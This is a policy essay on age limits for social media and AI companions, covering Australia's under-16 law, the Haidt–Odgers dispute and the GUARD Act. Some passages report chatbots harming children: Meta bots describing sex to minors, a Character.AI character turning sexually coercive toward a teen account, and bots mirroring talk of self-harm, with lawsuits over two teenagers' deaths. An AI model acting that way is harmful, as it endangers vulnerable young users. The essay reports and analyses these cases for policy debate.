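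American law treats pornography and social media differently. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify ages. The majority reasoned that minors have no constitutional right to material that is obscene for them, and that the burden on adults was incidental to keeping minors out. The ruling rejects the argument that age checks on adults are always unconstitutional, but it doesn't settle whether a state may keep a 15-year-old off Instagram, where the First Amendment protects most of what she would read and write. Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* counts 12 states with some restriction on minors' use of social media and reports that federal courts have blocked most of these laws, at least in part. Florida's minimum age of 14 is partly in effect.

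### Australia's first year

The Australian law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep people under 16 from having accounts. It sets no penalties for children or parents. The regulator, eSafety, judged that the law applies to Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube.

The platforms removed 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and more than 310,000 others by March, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia's new social media law beginning to have an impact*. Haidt, Iyer and Rausch wrote that the first 4.7 million belonged to an estimated 2.5 million children. Surveys of children show a much smaller change. For eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), researchers questioned 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before or around the time the law took effect and again three months later. The share with an account on a restricted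 platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, a drop of about a fifth, and the share who had used one in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Many of the removed accounts were probably dormant, duplicates or soon replaced.

Children mostly did not need elaborate workarounds to keep their accounts. Half of those who still had one said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly. Thirty-seven percent had listed their age as 16 or older, but few used a VPN. A University of Newcastle study of 408 adolescents found more evasion, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account, and 9% to 29%, depending on the platform, had used someone else's. More than 85% of those under 16 were still on restricted platforms.

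In *What the World Should Learn from Australia's Social Media Law*, published in TIME on 18 July 2026, Haidt, Iyer and Rausch replied to early claims that the law had failed. They argued that enforcement would improve with time and that critics had misunderstood the law's purpose. A companion piece, After Babel's *Australia's Social Media Policy Is Succeeding*, compares five studies. The two that asked about any use of the platforms found declines of 9% and 27%. An eSafety survey that asked about accounts found declines of 30% to 36% on Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. They concluded that accounts are the right measure because the law restricts accounts, not viewing.

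The distinction is fair, but eSafety's evaluation, which came out about two weeks later, found smaller declines by that measure. Accounts fell by about 23% on TikTok and 19% on Snapchat, and the changes on Instagram and Facebook were too small to distinguish from chance. The earlier figures seem to come from a survey of parents. In the evaluation, the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23% to 33%, so the parents surveyed earlier may have overstated the decline.

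Writing in Education Next, Sean Geraghty and Mike Goldstein support Haidt's aims but accuse him of changing his standard for success. They would judge the law by total screen time, and they want him to say in advance what results would change his mind. The charge is only partly right. In September 2025, three months before the law took effect, Iyer and Haidt had already explained in After Babel that it would delay accounts, not access to content. But Haidt had also promised that children would get countless hours back for sleep, study and friends, and a fall in the number of accounts doesn't show that they have.

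Other findings in the evaluation support Haidt's argument better. The share of children who said most people their age use social media fell from 85% to 74%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43% to 36%. The share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allow fell from 23% to 17%. If the collective action trap works as Haidt describes, these beliefs have to change before behaviour does. They have moved modestly in the right direction, although most children are still on the platforms.

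Well-being and time spent on offline activities hardly changed, while children used messaging apps and online games more often. Three months is too short to expect much more change, and the survey had no comparison group, so it could not easily have attributed a change to the law. eSafety planned further surveys for June and July 2026, the end of 2026 and the end of 2027.

In June 2026 the Australian government announced that it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026), the regulator was preparing a case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube by October. The High Court began hearing two challenges to the law on 3 November. The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group, says the law violates the freedom of political communication implied by Australia's constitution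 (McGuirk, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). Reddit makes a similar argument, adds an objection about privacy, and denies that it belongs in the same category as the other platforms.

### The countries that followed

Haidt spent 12 days in Davos, London and Brussels in early 2026 urging political leaders to adopt the limit. In *Why the World Is Drawing a Line on Social Media for Kids*, he says he met leaders from Indonesia, France, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and that Spain and the Netherlands announced their own plans just as he got home. He doesn't take credit for the shift, arguing in After Babel's longer version of the essay that politicians acted once "everyone knew that everyone knew" that an age limit would win votes. He says worldwide disgust in January at the sexualised images people were making with Grok, Elon Musk's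 chatbot, also helped.

France's National Assembly voted 130 to 21 that month for a limit of 15, and Britain announced its own ban for under-16s in June, as Requarth recounts in *Teen social media bans let adults off the hook*. Malaysia had passed a ban by April, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In conversation with Jonathan Haidt, author of The Anxious Generation* (2026). Education Next also lists Indonesia and Brazil. Denmark, Greece, Norway, Poland and Turkey have been working on legislation. Haidt praised France for acting decisively, although he writes in his own essay that a country choosing 15 will "condemn its children to an extra year" of social media during puberty. Most of these governments committed to a limit before anyone had published results from Australia.

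### The World Happiness Report and Candice Odgers

In their chapter, Haidt and Rausch name the two questions they had separated in their essay on KOSA. The "product safety question" is whether social media is reasonably safe for adolescents today, and the "historical trends question" is whether it caused much of the decline in adolescents' mental health during the 2010s. They answer no to the first and yes to the second, but the case for an age limit depends only on the first answer being right.

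They offer seven lines of evidence: testimony from young people, testimony from parents, teachers and clinicians, the companies' documents, and four kinds of academic study. In a survey they ran with the Harris Poll, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 27 wished TikTok had never been invented, compared with 15% for YouTube. In a British study of 10,904 children aged 14, those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour.

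Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, criticised *The Anxious Generation* in a 2024 review for *Nature*. She wrote that hundreds of researchers, herself included, had searched for the large effects Haidt describes and had found a mix of absent, small and inconsistent ones. Where studies found a link over time, she thought it suggested that young people already struggling used social media more, or differently. She blamed the rise in distress on a combination of other causes, and expected age limits to be ineffective or even to backfire.

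Her account of the historical trend matters least for the law, since an age limit depends only on the product safety question. The direction of causation matters much more. If girls turn to social media because they are depressed, closing their accounts will not treat the depression and may cut some of them off from support. The British study can't rule this out, and neither can the correlations Haidt gave the Senate. Haidt and Rausch also cite research in which heavy use predicted twice the later risk of depression. This is better evidence for their side, though a third factor, such as trouble at home, could still cause both.

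As in the argument over KOSA, this dispute does not cover sextortion or approaches from predators. Haidt and Rausch say they know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents suffer such direct harms each year. These are the harms an account limit is best suited to prevent, because a stranger needs some way to reach the child.

Haidt and Rausch ask readers to decide on the preponderance of the evidence because a mistake would only mean that children had waited until 16 to open an account. That understates what children would lose. In a Pew survey they cite, 74% of American teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52% said it made them feel they had people to support them through hard times. Haidt and Rausch set these answers aside, arguing that teenagers would report benefits from alcohol too. But a legislature deciding whether to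 take a product away has to count its benefits, even if they may be irrelevant to whether the product is safe.

Odgers's prediction that age limits would not work in practice is the one that Australia can test. The first results support Odgers on children's use of social media and Haidt on social norms. But half of the children who kept their accounts had never faced an age check, so the surveys have so far mostly measured the platforms' failure to apply the law.

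## Extending the rules to AI chatbots and companions, 2025 to 2026

Haidt thinks governments acted on social media only after it had become hard to remove from children's lives. He wants lawmakers to act on AI companions, chatbots that present themselves as friends, partners or confidants, while the products are still new.

### Haidt's statements on AI

In April 2025, Haidt discussed AI's effects on children in the interview *Our Kids Are the Least Flourishing Generation We Know Of* (2025). On 7 May he and his organisation, The Anxious Generation, signed a letter asking Meta to stop offering AI chatbots to anyone under 18. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Meta's chatbots would describe sexual acts to users who said they were minors. According to Fairplay's *Over 80 organizations call on Meta to stop harming kids* (2025), more than 80 organisations backed the letter, including the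 conservative Heritage Foundation and the consumer group Public Citizen.

That August, After Babel began a series on AI companions with *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We're Giving It Our Hearts*, by McLean, a former teacher who now develops AI for classrooms. She describes "emotional offloading", in which people take their troubles to a chatbot and lose practice at relationships with each other. In their introduction to the essay, Haidt and Rausch wrote that many of the companies behind social media were now building chatbots for children and did not deserve trust. They proposed no specific law, but McLean called for age limits with verification that protects privacy, the removal of sexualised or manipulative characters from services that children can reach, and design standards. She also advised parents not to allow companions, as currently designed, before 18. Before the holidays, Haidt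 and Rausch gave parents similar advice in After Babel's *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions* and extended it to AI toys.

At Davos in early 2026, Haidt told the World Economic Forum that there was "maybe one year" to avoid repeating the mistake. He wanted governments to hold companies responsible for the harm they cause people and to pass laws protecting minors, but not to legislate for adults.

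Haidt (2026) explained his position more fully in a TED talk on 15 April. He offered three principles of "techno-skepticism": protect the brain through puberty, put people and books before screens in schools, and "beware of artificial relationships for minors". By the third, he meant that children should not be given anything that conveys that it understands or cares about them, because it doesn't.

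His example was AI toys, which companies now market for children as young as two, according to the Associated Press' *A Reckoning on Social Media Addiction Came Late for Many Kids* (2026). Haidt argued that young children seek attachment to whoever responds to them. A chatbot in a teddy bear always responds, while parents are often busy, so the child may become attached to the bear and less attached to the parents. This is a prediction, and he cited no study of children who own such toys. It also gives little indication of how a chatbot would affect a 16-year-old.

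For older children he has a different argument. At Davos he said that children who grow up with chatbots as best friends will not learn to deal with people. At TED he supposed, for the sake of argument, that AI could provide excellent friends and romantic partners. He said people would still be unhappy because nobody would depend on them. This objection applies even to well-made chatbots, so no safety feature could resolve it. But it assumes that artificial friends replace human ones, and a girl who talks to a chatbot can also have friends who depend on her.

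Haidt discussed the subject again in October 2026 on the Brookings podcast *Parenting in an AI revolution* (2026). According to its summary, he sees AI as the largest disrupter of childhood yet.

### The coalition's recommendations and the GUARD Act

In November 2025 The Anxious Generation joined Common Sense Media, Public Citizen, the conservative group American Compass and others in recommending a law on chatbots. According to Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions*, the law would let only adults use chatbots that build relationships with users or are otherwise human-like. A chatbot would count as human-like if its behaviour might make someone think it had "humanity, sentience, emotions or desires".

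The recommendations resemble the *GUARD Act*, which U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced on 28 October 2025. The original bill would have made companies verify the age of everyone who used almost any AI chatbot. The Judiciary Committee narrowed the age checks to AI companions and tightened the definition of a companion.

| | Coalition, November 2025 | GUARD Act, as amended in 2026 |
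|---|---|---|
| Closed to under-18s | Chatbots that build relationships or behave in a human-like way | Chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship or emotional interaction, and that show affection, engage with a user's emotional disclosures or keep up a character |
| Age checks | "Reasonable" verification | Verification of every companion user, repeated periodically |
| Who may sue | Families, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | The US Attorney General, and state attorneys general for court orders |
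| Medical use | Possible exemption for therapy chatbots that meet medical device rules or have a doctor's supervision | No exemption |

The GUARD Act would also require chatbots in general to disclose at the start of each conversation that they are not human. A company could face fines of up to $250,000 if it knowingly or recklessly offered a chatbot that engaged minors in sexual conduct or induced them to harm themselves.

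The committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). In June it was still waiting for a vote of the full Senate, according to a critique by the technology think tank ITIF, *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions*. Like KOSA, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.

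A rival Senate bill, the CHATBOT Act, would let teenagers use chatbots with a parent's consent. Nhando (2026), in *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*, notes that the bill would give individuals the right to sue, as the coalition wanted, but would not require companies to verify ages. A child who lied about her age would therefore escape most of the bill's protections. States have moved faster than Congress. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts about 100 state chatbot bills in 2026, of which governors had signed 16.

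### Three products under the definitions

Which products these rules would cover depends on their wording, as three hypothetical products show. The first is a companion app whose character tells a boy that she loves him and missed him while he was at school. Both the coalition and the GUARD Act would clearly bar minors from it. Character.AI, the best-known such app, announced in autumn 2025 that it would ban users under 18, according to ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025).

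The second is a general assistant with a memory and a warm tone. It remembers that a 15-year-old had a chemistry test on Friday, and on Saturday it says it hopes the test went well. An adult would take this as politeness, but a nine-year-old might think the assistant really felt hope. If the coalition's test depends on what any person could believe, it covers nearly every polite chatbot. A company could comply by changing how the assistant talks to minors. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it introduced teen accounts that bar romantic chats and any suggestion that ChatGPT has personal feelings toward the user.

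The GUARD Act creates a different problem for this assistant because its definition of an AI companion includes emotional interactions "involving emotional disclosures from the user". If the girl describes a painful break-up and the assistant responds with sympathy, it may count as an AI companion. The company can't control what she tells the assistant, even though it can control how the assistant responds.

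The third product is a homework tutor that discusses only algebra. The GUARD Act exempts chatbots that give limited replies and can't go beyond a narrow purpose, so the tutor would probably be exempt even if it appeared as a cartoon owl. Under the coalition's definition, the tutor might have to stop telling the child that it was proud of her. Haidt's own rule is broader still. Taken literally, it would stop the tutor from conveying that it understands where a child went wrong, which a good tutor has to do, but he presumably means emotional understanding. He separately objects to giving each child a device in elementary school, but he told the TED audience that he would welcome one that ran only Khan Academy, with no internet.

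Public Citizen's *Model State Law* has a more workable definition than the coalition's. It lists what a chatbot may not do with minors, such as presenting itself as a friend, romantic partner or therapist, or prompting them to come back for emotional support. A company could still offer minors a version without those features.

### How far the social media proposals carry over

Haidt's proposals do not all transfer equally well to chatbots. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) criticises legislators for applying social media age verification and bans to chatbots. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours regulating AI, also considers the social media approach insufficient, because chatbots' human-like design creates a separate risk.

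The first difference is the age limit, which is 18 for chatbots and 16 for social media. Haidt bases the limit of 16 on puberty, which gives little reason to restrict a 17-year-old's use of chatbots more than her use of Instagram. A limit of 18 fits his remark that 18 would have been better for social media too. McLean argues for 18 because chatbots lack safeguards, and that argument would support a lower limit if companies improved their products.

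Haidt's distinction between accounts and content mostly disappears with chatbots. A child without a YouTube account can still watch videos, but a chatbot produces content only in conversation, so a law that bars her from using it also bars her from the content. Rules about features have the same difficulty, because a companion's most important features are the things it says. Unlike a ban on endless scrolling, a ban on messages such as "I missed you" restricts what the app may say. Haidt's side could answer that a chatbot that tells a child it loves her is making a false claim about a product, a kind of claim governments have long restricted.

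The collective action trap is also weaker for AI companions. A girl who leaves Instagram loses touch with classmates who stay, but giving up a companion does not cut her off from them. Her parents can refuse it with little harm to her social life, so Haidt's main reason for overriding parental consent applies less strongly. A similar trap may still arise if her friends spend their evenings with chatbots and have less time for her.

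Age limits would also have to be enforced more strictly for AI companions than for social networks. Haidt's target of keeping out 95% of underage users suits a social network, because children have less reason to join one without their classmates. But a companion is just as appealing to a child whose classmates don't use it.

Of Haidt's proposals, liability carries over best to chatbots, because Section 230 concerns what other people post, whereas a chatbot's replies come from the company's own software. Nhando thinks plaintiffs can plausibly argue that the law does not cover those replies. If courts agree, families will already have part of what Haidt asked for in London in 2021.

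### The evidence on teenagers and companions

The most cited figures come from Common Sense Media, a coalition member, which surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2025. McLean reports that 72% had used an AI companion and more than half used one regularly. Nearly a third found talking to an AI at least as satisfying as talking to a person, including 10% who found it more satisfying.

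These numbers need care because Common Sense Media defines companions broadly. Its representative told the Senate that the term covers more than dedicated companion apps (Torney, 2025, *Testimony of Robbie Torney*). Senator Chris Murphy, a sponsor of the GUARD Act, said that nearly 70% of teenagers were turning to chatbots as a substitute for friendship (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*). The survey does not support that claim. A smaller but still large group, about one in eight American teenagers, said in a Pew Research Center survey that autumn that they turned to chatbots for emotional support (Lin, 2026, *What palm readers and chatbots have in common*).

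Surveys of use cannot show harm, and most of the research on harm has studied adults. McLean cites a four-week randomised trial of 981 adults, in which those who used a chatbot more tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less social with people. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so lonelier people may have used it more. In a study of 1,006 adult Replika users, most of them students, 8% said the companion app had displaced their relationships with people, as did 13% of those in crisis. If teenagers are similar, the replacement Haidt fears would affect a minority of them, though perhaps those who most need friends.

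Other evidence concerns how the products behave. In *Artificial Intimacy*, Lerman and Chu analysed more than 30,000 snippets of chatbot conversations that users posted on Reddit. The chatbots tended to mirror users' emotions and rarely interrupted, even when the conversation turned to abuse or self-harm. People are more likely to post striking conversations than dull ones, so the sample cannot show how common such exchanges are. McLean ran a smaller test on Character.AI in 2025. Using an account registered to an adult, she tried four characters, including one that became sexually coercive after she typed only a few words. With an account registered to a 13-year-old, she could still talk to three of them, including the coercive one.

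The lawsuits offer the most detailed evidence about individual children. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell, died by suicide following months of romantic role-play with one of its chatbots, and she agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation or alerted them. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. The transcripts show what the software said to each boy, which is more than researchers usually know about an Instagram feed, but not whether either boy would have died without it. Raine was using a general assistant, so a law confined to companion apps would not have covered his case. Nhando adds that neither Senate bill would require a company to act on messages like Raine's.

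### The objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that the original GUARD Act could stop teenagers from getting homework help or asking a search engine a question. After the amendment, EFF acknowledged that Congress had improved the bill but argued that it might still cover a customer service chatbot that responds kindly to a frustrated customer. This example is weak because the exemption for narrow purposes should protect most such chatbots, but general assistants are a much harder case.

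The number of adults who would have to prove their age also depends on which chatbots the GUARD Act covers. If only companion apps count, few would. If ChatGPT counts, hundreds of millions of people might. Brown (2026) warned of that outcome in *How a Bill Banning AI Companions for Kids Could Usher in Widespread ID Checks*, a column in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. EFF says every permitted method is tied to a person's real identity, but the bill also allows any "commercially reasonable" method that can determine whether a user is an adult, which might include a face scan. But with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, many companies would prefer an ID. The bill also accepts age information from a phone's operating system, the method Haidt favours, if the user has given the phone's maker verified identification. Haidt told Sayers that Australia's check happens only once, whereas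 the GUARD Act would make companies repeat it.

ITIF objects that a ban would deprive children of tutoring, emotional support and practice at social skills, and would leave parents no say. EFF gives the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. ITIF would rather improve parental controls. That approach may have limits, since Torney testified that only 37% of parents knew about their teenagers' use of AI. Garcia had warned her son about online predators but thought Character.AI was something like a video game.

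On the lost benefits, Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, another coalition member, told Axios that companions can fill a lonely child's time for a while but are a "crutch" that weakens the ability to connect with others. He may be right, but a child without a chatbot will not always have a person to talk to instead. A paediatrician commenting on McLean's essay wrote that the children they refer for counselling wait weeks or months to see anyone.

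Taking companions away could also do harm. Public Citizen supports a ban but warns that abrupt changes to chatbots have set off mental health crises in users who depended on them. It recommends that companies phase out children's access. The GUARD Act would instead freeze every companion account on the day it took effect, 180 days after enactment, until its user proved they were an adult.

### The burden of proof

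Haidt's broadest answer to these objections is that companies should have to prove their products safe before children get them. This goes further than his 2021 standard, the preponderance of the evidence, under which critics still had to show that social media was probably harmful. Nobody has yet shown that AI companions are probably harmful to teenagers in general, so the outcome depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Haidt told the TED audience that technology companies "have earned our distrust". That is a good reason to be strict with Meta, which makes both social media and AI companions, but a weaker reason to be strict with a company that has never run a social network.

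Haidt compares chatbots with other dangerous consumer products, though medicine is a closer model for what he wants. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* contrasts medical devices, which need rigorous testing, with information technology, which has little oversight. Medical trials usually test a product that stays much the same, but AI companies replace their models every few months, so a chatbot would be obsolete by the time it passed the "years of testing" Haidt wants for AI therapists. A regulator would have to decide when results for one version could count as evidence about the next.

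In *From Bans to Recalls*, Bernstein (2026) argues that bans on companions for children work like product recalls, which keep a product off the market until its maker makes it safe. That would partly answer ITIF, since children would get the benefits back once companies fixed the products. But under the GUARD Act, a company that proved its companion harmless still could not offer it to a 17-year-old. Nhando also points out that neither Senate bill would require safety tests for the chatbots that children could still use.

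The coalition's possible exemption for therapy chatbots is closer to Haidt's principle, because a company could gain access to minors by meeting medical standards. He seems willing to accept AI therapists that have been tested to those standards. It is less clear that he would accept an artificial friend, since a companion could pass every safety test and still leave a child with nobody who depends on her.
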